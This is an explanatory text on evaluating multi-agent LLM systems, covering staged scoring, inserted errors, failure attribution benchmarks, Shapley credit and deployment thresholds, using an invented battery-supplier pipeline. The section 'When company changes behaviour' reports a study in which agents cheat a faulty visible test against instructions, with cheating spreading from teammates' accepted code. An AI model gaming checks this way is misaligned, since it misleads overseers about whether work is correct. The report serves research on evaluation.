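Engineers can find the weak stage by scoring each stage only on cases that the earlier stages handled correctly. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this approach in a system built for a large client, where one agent decides which specialist agents should handle a query. The engineers scored document retrieval and the final answers only for queries that had gone to the right specialists. Otherwise, a tax query sent to the holiday-policy index by mistake would have counted as a retrieval failure.

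These scores can be multiplied without assuming independence. Suppose that, out of 100 requests to the supplier check, the planner asks the right questions for 95, the researcher takes correct notes for 90 of those, and the writer produces a correct draft from 88 of those. Each stage's score is a share of the cases that reached it correct, so the product is the share of all requests that end in a correct draft:

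*95/100 × 90/95 × 88/90 = 88/100*

Each agent's score still depends on which requests the agents before it handle correctly. Suppose the planner fails on the ten hardest of 100 requests, and the researcher handles 86 of the other 90 correctly, for a score of 96%. Engineers then fix the planner, so the researcher is scored on all 100 requests. If it handles only four of the ten hard ones correctly, its score drops to 90%, although the researcher itself has not changed.

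Someone also has to decide what counts as correct intermediate work. Microsoft's engineers had subject experts label the right agents, documents and passages for each query. For web searches, the engineers stopped requiring an exact URL match, because pages move and another page may be just as good.

This method, by design, doesn't measure how a stage handles bad input. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, therefore compares the last stage's error rates after clean and after faulty earlier steps. Earlier errors carried over, but they weren't the main source of final errors. However, one of its two paths had only two faulty cases, too few to report a rate.

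### Inserting errors on purpose

Researchers can insert mistakes instead of waiting for them to occur naturally, as Yu and colleagues did. An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), used software either to turn an agent into one that makes mistakes or to put mistakes into its messages. A hierarchical team lost 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other, or adding an inspector to review and correct messages, helped teams recover from up to 96.4% of the errors.

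*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested a pipeline much like the supplier check. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Only the researcher has access to the filings. Software altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output for 140 questions, typically by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, also without access to the filings, then checked the output of every stage for suspicious claims. It caught 72.0% of the altered numbers in the researcher's output, but only 50.9% in the final report.

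Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to errors changing form. For example, a wrong cost figure becomes a growth rate and then a confident claim about rising costs, which makes the original number harder to check. This is plausible, but the disappearance of some errors could also explain part of the decline. When they ran the pipeline with another model and no checks, about 39% of the errors were gone by the final report, so a judge could not have caught them there.

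They also tried an automatic check that compares numbers with reference values:

| Where the check runs | Errors that survive | Reports without an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

This overstates the importance of timing, because the checks at the handoffs passed corrections on, while the check after the last agent could only report errors, since no agent remained to correct them. In the supplier check, by contrast, the checker can return a draft to the writer. In about a third of the cases that early checking caught, the wrong number disappeared but the right one never replaced it.

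The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and the two later checks had detection rates of 51.7% and 10.7%. Together, the three checks missed 23.1% of the errors, whereas they would have missed 10.6% if they missed errors independently (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). They all used the same method, so the later checks mostly missed the errors the first had missed.

An inserted error can also distort the scores. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which a booking agent gave the wrong destination for a trip. The judge had penalised agents for mentioning a teammate's mistake, even though a good checker should mention it.

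### When company changes behaviour

An agent's tendencies can depend on what it sees its teammates do, but repair and harm rates don't account for this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit the test and to report the task if it was impossible.

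Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code from the previous round, where code that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures come from teams in which Vaid planted no cheats, so the problem itself might have led to both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% cheated when the file contained no cheat and 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. An accepted cheat also raised the rate for GPT-4.1 (9% without it, 86% with it) and for GPT-5.6 Terra (17% without it, 58% with it). Luna's starting rate was probably high because the instructions included a statement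 that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that statement, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected the agents that came next. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated. The rejected code still contained a working method. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, but when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

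Cheating didn't always carry over to later problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

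Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% isn't an estimate for other kinds of work. The result is still a good reason to test agents with the material they will see in use. If the manufacturer gives the writer earlier approved reports as examples, the engineers should include one with a guessed expiry date and count how often the writer starts guessing too.

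## Finding the agent and step responsible for an outcome

If the supplier check approves the wrong battery pack, the engineers need to know which of its four agents to fix. Repair and harm rates describe an agent's average behaviour, and scores for input words cover only one output, so the engineers can't use either to find the mistake in a particular run.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

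Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tried explanations of both kinds. They first trained two simple classifiers to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs, and checked whether small changes to the data altered the ranking of the most important words. This check measures the rankings' reliability but not their validity. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the changes, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for the simpler classifier and 0.61 for the other, a small neural network.

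The team then collected agent runs on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 checked each trace, without access to the outcome, for violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and keeping consistent track of the task's state. An agent breaks the state-tracking rule if, for example, it keeps using a booking's old details after changing them.

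On the airline tasks, the judge found faulty state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. They correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the study made twelve such comparisons. The study also used all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 faulty ones that the Princeton team left out, so some "failed" runs may have been correct. On AssistantBench, faulty state tracking was slightly less common in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded, too few for a useful comparison.

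The finding that attribution can't diagnose a failed run follows largely from the study's design. To apply SHAP to the agents, the team reduced each airline run to the judge's six yes-or-no marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and calculated which marks most affected its predictions. The marks don't record individual steps, so SHAP couldn't have found the step where a run went wrong.

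The judge's marks are more useful for debugging because an engineer can look up the violation in the trace. But the violation may not have caused the failure. The judge found incorrect tool use in 45% of the successful airline runs and only 32% of the failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly shows correlation.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test that others could score. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would turn failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

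*decisive step = the earliest t for which the run succeeds once step t is corrected*

Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Suppose the correct label for the BX-40 failure is the step where the researcher opened the wrong page. A judge that picks the step where the researcher wrote its note has the right agent but the wrong step.

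The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that need web searches, files or calculation. Of these runs, 126 come from teams of agents that software put together, and none has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with separate agents for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files, and the longest has 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. Each first labelled a third of the runs and noted which labels they were unsure of, which was 15% to 30% of them. They then discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or just under half an hour per run.

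The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts worked this out by reading logs and visiting the web pages the agents had used. They didn't correct the step and rerun the system.

### Having a judge read the trace

The simplest method gives the trace to a language model and asks for the agent and step. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
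- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%. The 14.2% figure is out of date, though people still quote it as the state of the art. It is also an average over four quite different settings, short and long runs, each with and without the correct answer to the question. The table reports short and long runs separately, and its GPT-4o judges did not see the correct answer.

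| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all at once (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, binary search (2025) | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
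| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

In 2025, none of the three versions beat random choice at finding the responsible step in short runs. In long runs, the judge that read everything at once picked the labeled step about 4% of the time, but came within five steps of it 43% of the time. All three versions most often picked the web-browsing agent as the one responsible in long runs, as the experts did. This agreement can help a team decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

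*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the newest models. Its percentages are consistent with tests on 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. If so, the best step accuracy on long runs, 39.3%, is 11 out of 28, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The ranking of these models therefore means very little, but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance.

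*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which gets similar results from the much older GPT-4o by dividing the work between software and the model. The software finds the step where the failure becomes visible, works out which steps used information from which others, and traces the faulty information back to its source. It also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This produces at most four candidates. The model considers whether a small correction to each would have prevented the failure, then picks one. EMFA has built-in rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that followed it, but another team of experts might settle those cases differently.

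Long traces are hard to judge because related steps can be far apart and agents repeat or paraphrase one another's text. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content backwards, but it sends the judge only the linked steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest. Across Who&When and a newer benchmark whose traces average 156 steps, it beat the most accurate competitor by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

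Zheng and colleagues suspected that models' internal activity contains information about mistakes that is missing from their written answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models, and it identified the right step much more often than the written answers did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, step accuracy on the short runs was 47.6% with the classifier and at most 14.3% with prompting. However, the classifier was trained on labels by the same experts, so it may partly have learned where in a log they tend to place the error.

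Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a good judge can't tell from a finished trace whether a step caused a failure or merely accompanied it, because the trace doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. They want anyone who blames a step to change it and run the agents again.

### Changing a step and running it again

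Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reruns in *AgenTracer* to label runs without human experts. For each failed run, a model that is given the correct answer proposes a small correction to each step in order, without revealing the answer. The software makes the correction and reruns everything after it. The decisive step is the first one whose correction leads to success. The team also inserted mistakes into successful runs and kept the cases that then failed. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the team used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find errors.

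Luck can affect these labels. Suppose a system would succeed in 30% of reruns regardless of which step was corrected. If the software tries one rerun per step and stops at the first success, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that it labels one of the first three steps as responsible, even if all three were fine. Several reruns per correction would reduce the problem but require more computation.

Training on labelled failures may not carry over to other systems. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to name faulty agents. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing faulty agents and wrongly blaming others, was 74 on the benchmark it had trained on and 38 on Who&When. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, scored 42 on the first benchmark and 56 on Who&When.

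Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with luck by measuring how often the run fails rather than whether it fails once. The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose a step and keep everything before it as recorded.
2. Have the same agent make that decision again, with no correction or hint.
3. Let the rest of the run continue, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original failure, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

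Suppose the engineers do this 100 times for each of five steps in the BX-40 run, with these invented results:

| Step that the agent repeats | Wrong approvals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Planner writes the questions | 12 |
| Researcher chooses a page | 10 |
| Researcher writes the note | 70 |
| Writer drafts the report | 100 |
| Checker approves the report | 100 |

The planner's questions were fine, but its step seems to matter a great deal because repeating it also repeats the choice of page, and the researcher usually chooses the right one. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the step responsible. Shah proposes blaming the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Here that is the note, because the researcher could still have noticed the wrong model number on the page.

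Who&When's rule would assign responsibility to the choice of page, since that is the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Both answers are reasonable, because the error began with the page and the note was the last chance to stop it. But a method that follows one rule will lose points on a benchmark that follows the other.

Shah's rule also depends on the number of reruns. If the checker caught this mistake 2% of the time, 100 reruns would probably not reveal that, but several thousand would, and the blame would move from the researcher to the checker. The method also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time, because repeating the decision changes nothing. To find one, the engineers have to replace the decision with a different one, which the software also allows.

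Shah tested the method on small artificial models whose true causes were known, and it found the right step. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents. Tools with lasting effects are another obstacle, because finding out why an agent issued a refund could mean issuing it 100 times. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools instead.

Reruns also require an accurate copy of the agent's situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Agreement among copies therefore doesn't prove that the restoration worked. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined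 which tool calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

The final result was the same in all 24 cases, and a fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, so it isn't clear how much damage such errors do in practice. A method that averages over many random reruns needs the restored system to fail about as often as the original, but it doesn't need to reproduce the original run's random choices exactly. Engineers can check the failure rate by rerunning from a saved state without changing anything.

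### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Sometimes more than one agent is responsible for a failure. Suppose a research agent writes a wrong date and a checking agent overlooks it. Correcting either agent's mistake would prevent the failure, so each seems fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to 200%.

Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP, divide credit for a result among the agents that produced it. Each agent's share is the difference it makes when it joins a group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that changes nothing gets zero, and the shares add up to the total. An agent that makes the result worse gets a negative share.

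For a worked example, keep the planner and writer fixed and divide the credit between the researcher (R) and the checker (C). Let *v* be the share of correct verdicts on a set of old requests:

| Agents present | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Researcher only | 80% |
| Checker only | 45% |
| Both | 90% |

If the researcher joins first, it adds 40 points and the checker then adds 10. If the checker joins first, it adds 5 points and the researcher adds 45. The averages are

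*R = (40 + 45) / 2 = 42.5*

*C = (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5*

and they add up to 50, the full difference between having neither agent and having both. With two agents, the engineers have to test four groups. With ten agents there would be 1,024, so software usually works from a random sample, as it does for SHAP.

The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide what the writer should receive in the "checker only" row, because the writer works from the researcher's notes and that row has no researcher. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a list of the agents present doesn't settle this. The same group can produce different results depending on the order of the agents, who receives which message, and what later agents do with it.

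The researcher's share of the credit depends on what the engineers replace it with when they remove it. In the table, the writer might have received an empty page instead of the researcher's output, but the engineers could just as well have given it a basic search tool. Suppose the pipeline then reaches 70% without either agent and 75% with only the checker, while the other two rows stay the same. The researcher's share drops by 30 points to (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5, and the checker's stays at 7.5, even though the real pipeline hasn't changed.

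Shah also uses Shapley values, but keeps every agent, leaving some steps as recorded and having the agents repeat the others. In an artificial case where a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, this method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, close to the correct values. The dependence between agents can cause problems here too. If the researcher writes a new note but the writer's report stays as recorded, the report may cite a date that no longer appears in any note.

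Jiang and colleagues propose assigning credit without reruns. A language model breaks the final answer into the parts that earn marks and traces each part back through the run to the agents that supplied or changed it. The agents needed for a part share its credit equally. In the supplier check, the researcher and the writer would each get half the credit for the expiry date, and a checker that approved the report unchanged would get nothing.

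The two methods ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81) on a three-agent medical question-answering system where ordinary Shapley values were well defined, and the new method needed 85.7% fewer model calls. Ordinary Shapley values work when the result depends only on which agents take part. This is nearly true of three agents that answer separately and then vote, but not of the supplier check.

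The new method has its own weaknesses. It relies on a model to interpret what each agent took from the others, and the team doesn't claim that there is one correct interpretation. The team also found that some agents contributed little to the answer but did a lot of damage when they failed, and the damage matters more to an engineer investigating a failure.

### When experts name different steps

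Every accuracy figure for Who&When depends on each failed run having one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a single label is the wrong target. For example, one expert may believe that an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another finds it acceptable to start with the code. They will blame different steps, and both can defend their choice.

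To measure this, the team built MP-Bench from 289 runs of the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three experts independently reviewed every step of every run, marked those that contributed to the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 27.8% were marked by two and 56.1% by just one.

MP-Bench therefore replaces the single label with a ranking of steps by how many experts marked them. Each model reads a run three times and ranks the steps by how often it blames them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the experts' top steps are near the top of the model's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from the hand-built system and 0.79 on the other runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked better still.

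In and colleagues conclude that earlier models did badly because of the Who&When benchmark rather than a lack of ability. The evidence supports only part of this. Their tests on MP-Bench used newer models than the original Who&When study, several readings per run and more lenient scoring, and any of these could explain the better results. Newer models also do far better on Who&When, even with its single labels.

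The 56.1% figure probably overstates how much the experts disagree. MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, whereas Who&When labels only the earliest decisive one, so two MP-Bench experts who agree on the main error may still disagree about minor ones. Some steps that only one expert marked may also be errors that the other two overlooked rather than disputed.

Even moderate disagreement between experts limits the accuracy a judge can score when each run has only one label. Suppose experts would all name the same step in 60 of 100 runs and split evenly between two steps in the other 40. A judge that always names a defensible step, but can't guess which one the label contains, would match the label in the first 60 runs and half of the other 40, for a score of 80%. A reported accuracy of 52% would then be about two thirds of the achievable score. Nobody knows the real limit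 for Who&When, because the experts labelled separate runs and settled their doubts by discussion, which left no full set of independent labels to compare.

Small differences between methods are even less meaningful. EMFA beats the previous best method on the long runs by 3.45 percentage points, which is 2 runs out of 58. If the experts' doubts were spread evenly, they had doubts about 9 to 17 of the 58.

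Agent accuracy falls less when experts disagree about two steps by the same agent, as with the researcher's page and its note. But an expert could also blame the planner for not asking the researcher to confirm the model number. A short list of suspect steps would help the engineers more than a single verdict, and they can change and rerun the top few to see which changes prevent the failure. They should also look beyond the list, because a method that must name a step in the trace can't attribute the failure to the people who designed the checker to work without the web pages.

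## From separate measures to a deployment decision

With all these scores in hand, the manufacturer still has to decide whether to use its supplier check. Suppose the engineers have built two versions. Version A stores every prompt and web page but runs on an older model. Version B runs on a newer model and stores less. The engineers test both on the same 1,000 requests and get these invented results:

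| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Explanations that pass a changed-fact test | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Requests without a wrongful approval | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The second row comes from the earlier test in which the engineers change a fact such as an expiry date. The last row shows approvals of packs that break the safety rule. Version A approved one such pack and version B approved 12.

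### An average, a profile or a set of minimums

With equal weights, version A averages 0.91 and version B 0.88. If rewording counts for 40% and the other three measures for 20% each, A gets 0.89 and B gets 0.90. Version B scores higher once rewording has more than about 36% of the weight. The test results don't determine which weights are right. There are good reasons for an auditor to prefer equal weights and for a purchasing officer who types in a hurry to prefer giving rewording 40%.

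Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, give a general formula for an average of this kind:

*M = w₁T + w₂E + w₃U + w₄C*

*T*, *E*, *U* and *C* are scores for trustworthiness, explainability, performance from the user's point of view, and coordination between agents. The weights depend on the application, so a hospital might give more weight to trustworthiness and explainability. Raza and colleagues warn that a single number can mask specific weaknesses, and recommend publishing the separate scores with it.

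The supplier check shows how badly an average can mask a failure. Under the weights that favour version B, its 11 extra wrongful approvals lower its average by only 0.002, while its better handling of rewording adds 0.06. The last row of the table also makes the problem look small, because most of the 1,000 packs should pass. If only 100 should have failed, version B approved 12% of the packs it was supposed to stop.

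A profile is the table without a total. It still shows the 12 approvals, but two managers can read the same profile and choose different versions. That is an advantage if they disagree about what matters, because they have to argue about it openly.

Suppose the manufacturer instead sets minimums of 0.95 for trace completeness, 0.80 for explanations, 0.90 for rewording and 0.999 for the last row. Version A fails on rewording and version B fails on everything else, so neither is ready, although an average would still have ranked one of them first. The engineers can also see from the minimums that they need to make version A cope better with rewording.

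If the minimum score is 0.95, a system that scores 0.949 fails and one that scores 0.951 passes, although the difference is probably noise. Adding more minimums makes an adequate system more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. Minimums also don't account for how far a version exceeds them, so they can't be used to choose between two versions that both pass.

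All three methods start from totals, which don't show whether different failures happen in the same runs. To learn how many reports have both the right verdict and the right certificate, the engineers have to check both conditions in each run.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark that measures task completion and rule compliance together. It gives agents web tasks along with company rules, for example about asking for the user's consent. Agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

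### Scores proposed for teams of agents

Raza and colleagues propose two scores for multi-agent systems. The Component Synergy Score (CSS) is about how well agents work together, and Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) is about how correctly and efficiently they use tools. The review describes both in words and calls them novel. Al-Refai and colleagues instead credit them to a June 2024 white paper by a company called RagaAI, and give formulas:

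*TUE = α × tool selection accuracy + β × tool usage efficiency + γ × API call precision*

*CSS = CCUR × WCI / (1 + CCR)*

The first formula combines how often the agent picks the most suitable tool, how well it avoids wasted calls, and how accurately it fills in the details of each call. The user sets the weights α, β and γ.

Suppose the researcher agent scores 0.98 for choosing tools and 0.90 for efficiency, but gets the details right in only 70% of its calls, and many of the errors are wrong model numbers. With equal weights, its TUE is 0.86. With weights of 0.6 for tool choice, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.1 for details, it is 0.93. Neither score is low enough to cause alarm, even though a wrong model number is about the most dangerous mistake the researcher can make in the supplier check.

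*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) defines a similar score with fixed point values. An agent gets +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the total is divided by the number of opportunities. A score of 0.6 over ten opportunities means eight good uses and two misuses. Fixed values leave less to the tester's discretion, although someone still has to decide which use was best.

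The terms of the synergy score need more explanation:

- CCUR, the cross-component utilization rate, is the share of the agents' outputs that other agents successfully take in.
- WCI, the workflow cohesion index, is the inverse of the average delay between agents, and 1 is supposed to mean an immediate handoff.
- CCR, the component conflict rate, is the number of redundant tasks or deadlocks divided by the number of task cycles.

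The definition of WCI doesn't work as written. The inverse of a two-second delay is 0.5 if measured in seconds and 30 if measured in minutes, and an immediate handoff means dividing by zero.

Even with that fixed, the score measures smooth cooperation rather than correct results. In the BX-40 run, the researcher passed on a certificate for the wrong pack, and the writer used everything it received. If the handoffs were quick and no agent repeated any work, the CSS would be 1, even though the pipeline approved the pack. If a better checker caught the mistake and sent the draft back, and the software counted the second draft as a redundant task in one of four cycles, the score would fall to 1/1.25, or 0.80, even though the pipeline had caught the error.

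Neither review tests either score on data. Raza and colleagues say that theirs is a conceptual survey, and Al-Refai and colleagues report no results for the two formulas, so a reader can't tell whether a CSS of 0.8 is good. Al-Refai and colleagues also use TUE for both the larger score and one of its three parts, tool usage efficiency, so a reader has to check which one a number refers to.

Raza and colleagues reproduce a trust score too:

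*T = (C + R + I) / S*

*C* is the agent's credibility, *R* its reliability, *I* its alignment with the user, and *S* its self-orientation, meaning how far it pursues its own goals over the user's. Small changes in *S* affect the score much more than small changes in the other three. If *C*, *R* and *I* are 0.9 and *S* is 0.1, the score is 27. Raising *C* to 1 increases the score to 28, while lowering *S* to 0.05 instead doubles it to 54. *S* is also the hardest of the four to measure, so the formula is better used as an illustration.

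Bollikonda (2026), in *Adaptive Trust Metrics for Multi-LLM Systems*, proposes scoring each answer as the system produces it. Several models answer a query, and software combines signals about their uncertainty, their compliance with rules and possible bias. The general form is again a weighted sum:

*trust score = w₁ × certainty + w₂ × compliance + w₃ × freedom from bias*

The software compares the result with a threshold for the industry, and answers that score below it go to a person. "Adaptive" means that weights and thresholds can change with the setting, the models and the regulations.

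Sending doubtful cases to a person is sensible, and an average over 1,000 tests can't do it. But the paper's two "case studies", on medical triage and financial fraud, describe how such a system might work and contain no measurements, so the paper has no data to support its statement that the method reduces false alarms. Bollikonda does raise two good objections, that models may agree for the wrong reasons and that a score users can't interpret puts a "black box on top of a black box".

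A fair test of the trust score would count how many of the wrong reports it sends to the purchasing officer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong and the score sends the officer 200. If those 200 include 45 of the wrong reports, the score works. If they include only ten, it does no better than picking 200 reports at random, which would also find ten on average. The test would have to be repeated whenever the weights change, because a score of 0.8 may no longer mean the same thing.

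### What a score of 0.86 justifies

*Addressing trust requirements in the design of an open-source … chatbot* (Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues, 2026), a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did collect data. The researchers built a chatbot that answers employees' questions about staff policy. It searches the policy documents, and one agent discards passages that seem irrelevant. A second agent writes an answer with citations, and a third checks it against five yes-or-no criteria and can send it back up to three times. If no passage is relevant enough, the chatbot declines to answer.

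The abstract reports two results that need explanation: scores of at least 0.86 on "trust-aligned metrics", and 9 of 11 participants endorsing the chatbot as ready for field deployment.

The agents ran on Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The team wrote 14 invented policy documents and asked ten simple questions 20 times each. They then had software reword each question nine ways and ran all ten wordings five times. These are the averages over the ten questions, with the lowest result for any one of them:

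| Measure | Original wording, average | All wordings, average | All wordings, lowest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Relevance of the retrieved text | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Groundedness and answer relevance average above 0.86, but some individual questions score well below that, and so does the retrieved text. The weakest question for answer relevance was "How many vacation days do I get?", surely one of the most common questions a personnel department receives. Its score fell from 0.86 to 0.65 when the rewordings were included.

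The team tested the system with ordinary rewordings, not attacks, and left security for later, although the abstract calls the results in the middle column "adversarial robustness". The measure is also an average score across all wordings, including the original, rather than the drop in score when the wording changes. A system that did equally badly with every wording would therefore get a low robustness score even though rewording didn't affect its performance.

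Some of the low scores were judging errors. The judge marked answers down for citing their source because it rated the citations irrelevant to the question, although several of the employees liked them. It also gave one answer zero for groundedness because of a pronoun. The team looked into low scores like these but didn't systematically check high ones, so nobody knows how many wrong answers received high scores.

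The figure of 9 of 11 is harder to explain. The study's 11 participants were six employees and five AI experts, but only five of the employees gave interviews about the finished chatbot. Four of them said they would use it if it stayed accurate and transparent. Adding the five experts would make nine, but their workshop took place before the final version existed. The interviewees also watched a demonstration that used prepared questions and showed the correct answers beside the chatbot's, and the interviewers told them to assume that security was adequate.

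A result like this is enough to justify a supervised trial, in which employees can open the cited document and ask a person if something looks wrong. It doesn't justify replacing the personnel department's help desk, and Axetorn and colleagues conclude that the chatbot needs more refinement and rigorous testing before real use. The study also had no single-agent version to compare with, so it doesn't show that three agents are better than one.

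### Rules for measuring and releasing

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey from May 2026, set out rules that would have prevented several of these problems:

- Report averages with 95% confidence intervals.
- Report results for ordinary, unfamiliar and hostile conditions separately, and never average stress tests with ordinary results.
- Record the version of everything that affects the result, including prompts, tools and permissions as well as the model.
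- When an LLM judge does the scoring, publish its prompt and how often it agrees with people.
- Count rule violations at each step as well as failures of whole runs, since an agent can reach a good result by a forbidden route.

The second rule matters because stress tests are usually a small share of all tests. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a drone benchmark on which leading models scored at least 0.95 for completing missions and for safety, but lost 30% to 40% of their performance when the network was bad. If a model scored 0.95 on a good network and 0.60 on a bad one, and one test in ten used the bad network, its average would still be 0.915.

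Version A of the supplier check made one wrongful approval in 1,000 requests, which just meets the manufacturer's limit. But the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from almost zero to about 0.56%, more than five times the limit. The test shows that version A is probably safer than version B, but not that it is safe enough.

Qi and colleagues recommend setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and minimums for the quality of the records. A team should then look for the highest success rate or the lowest cost only among the systems that pass. This seems the best available approach because convenience cannot then offset a dangerous approval. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of the average in their overall reliability score.

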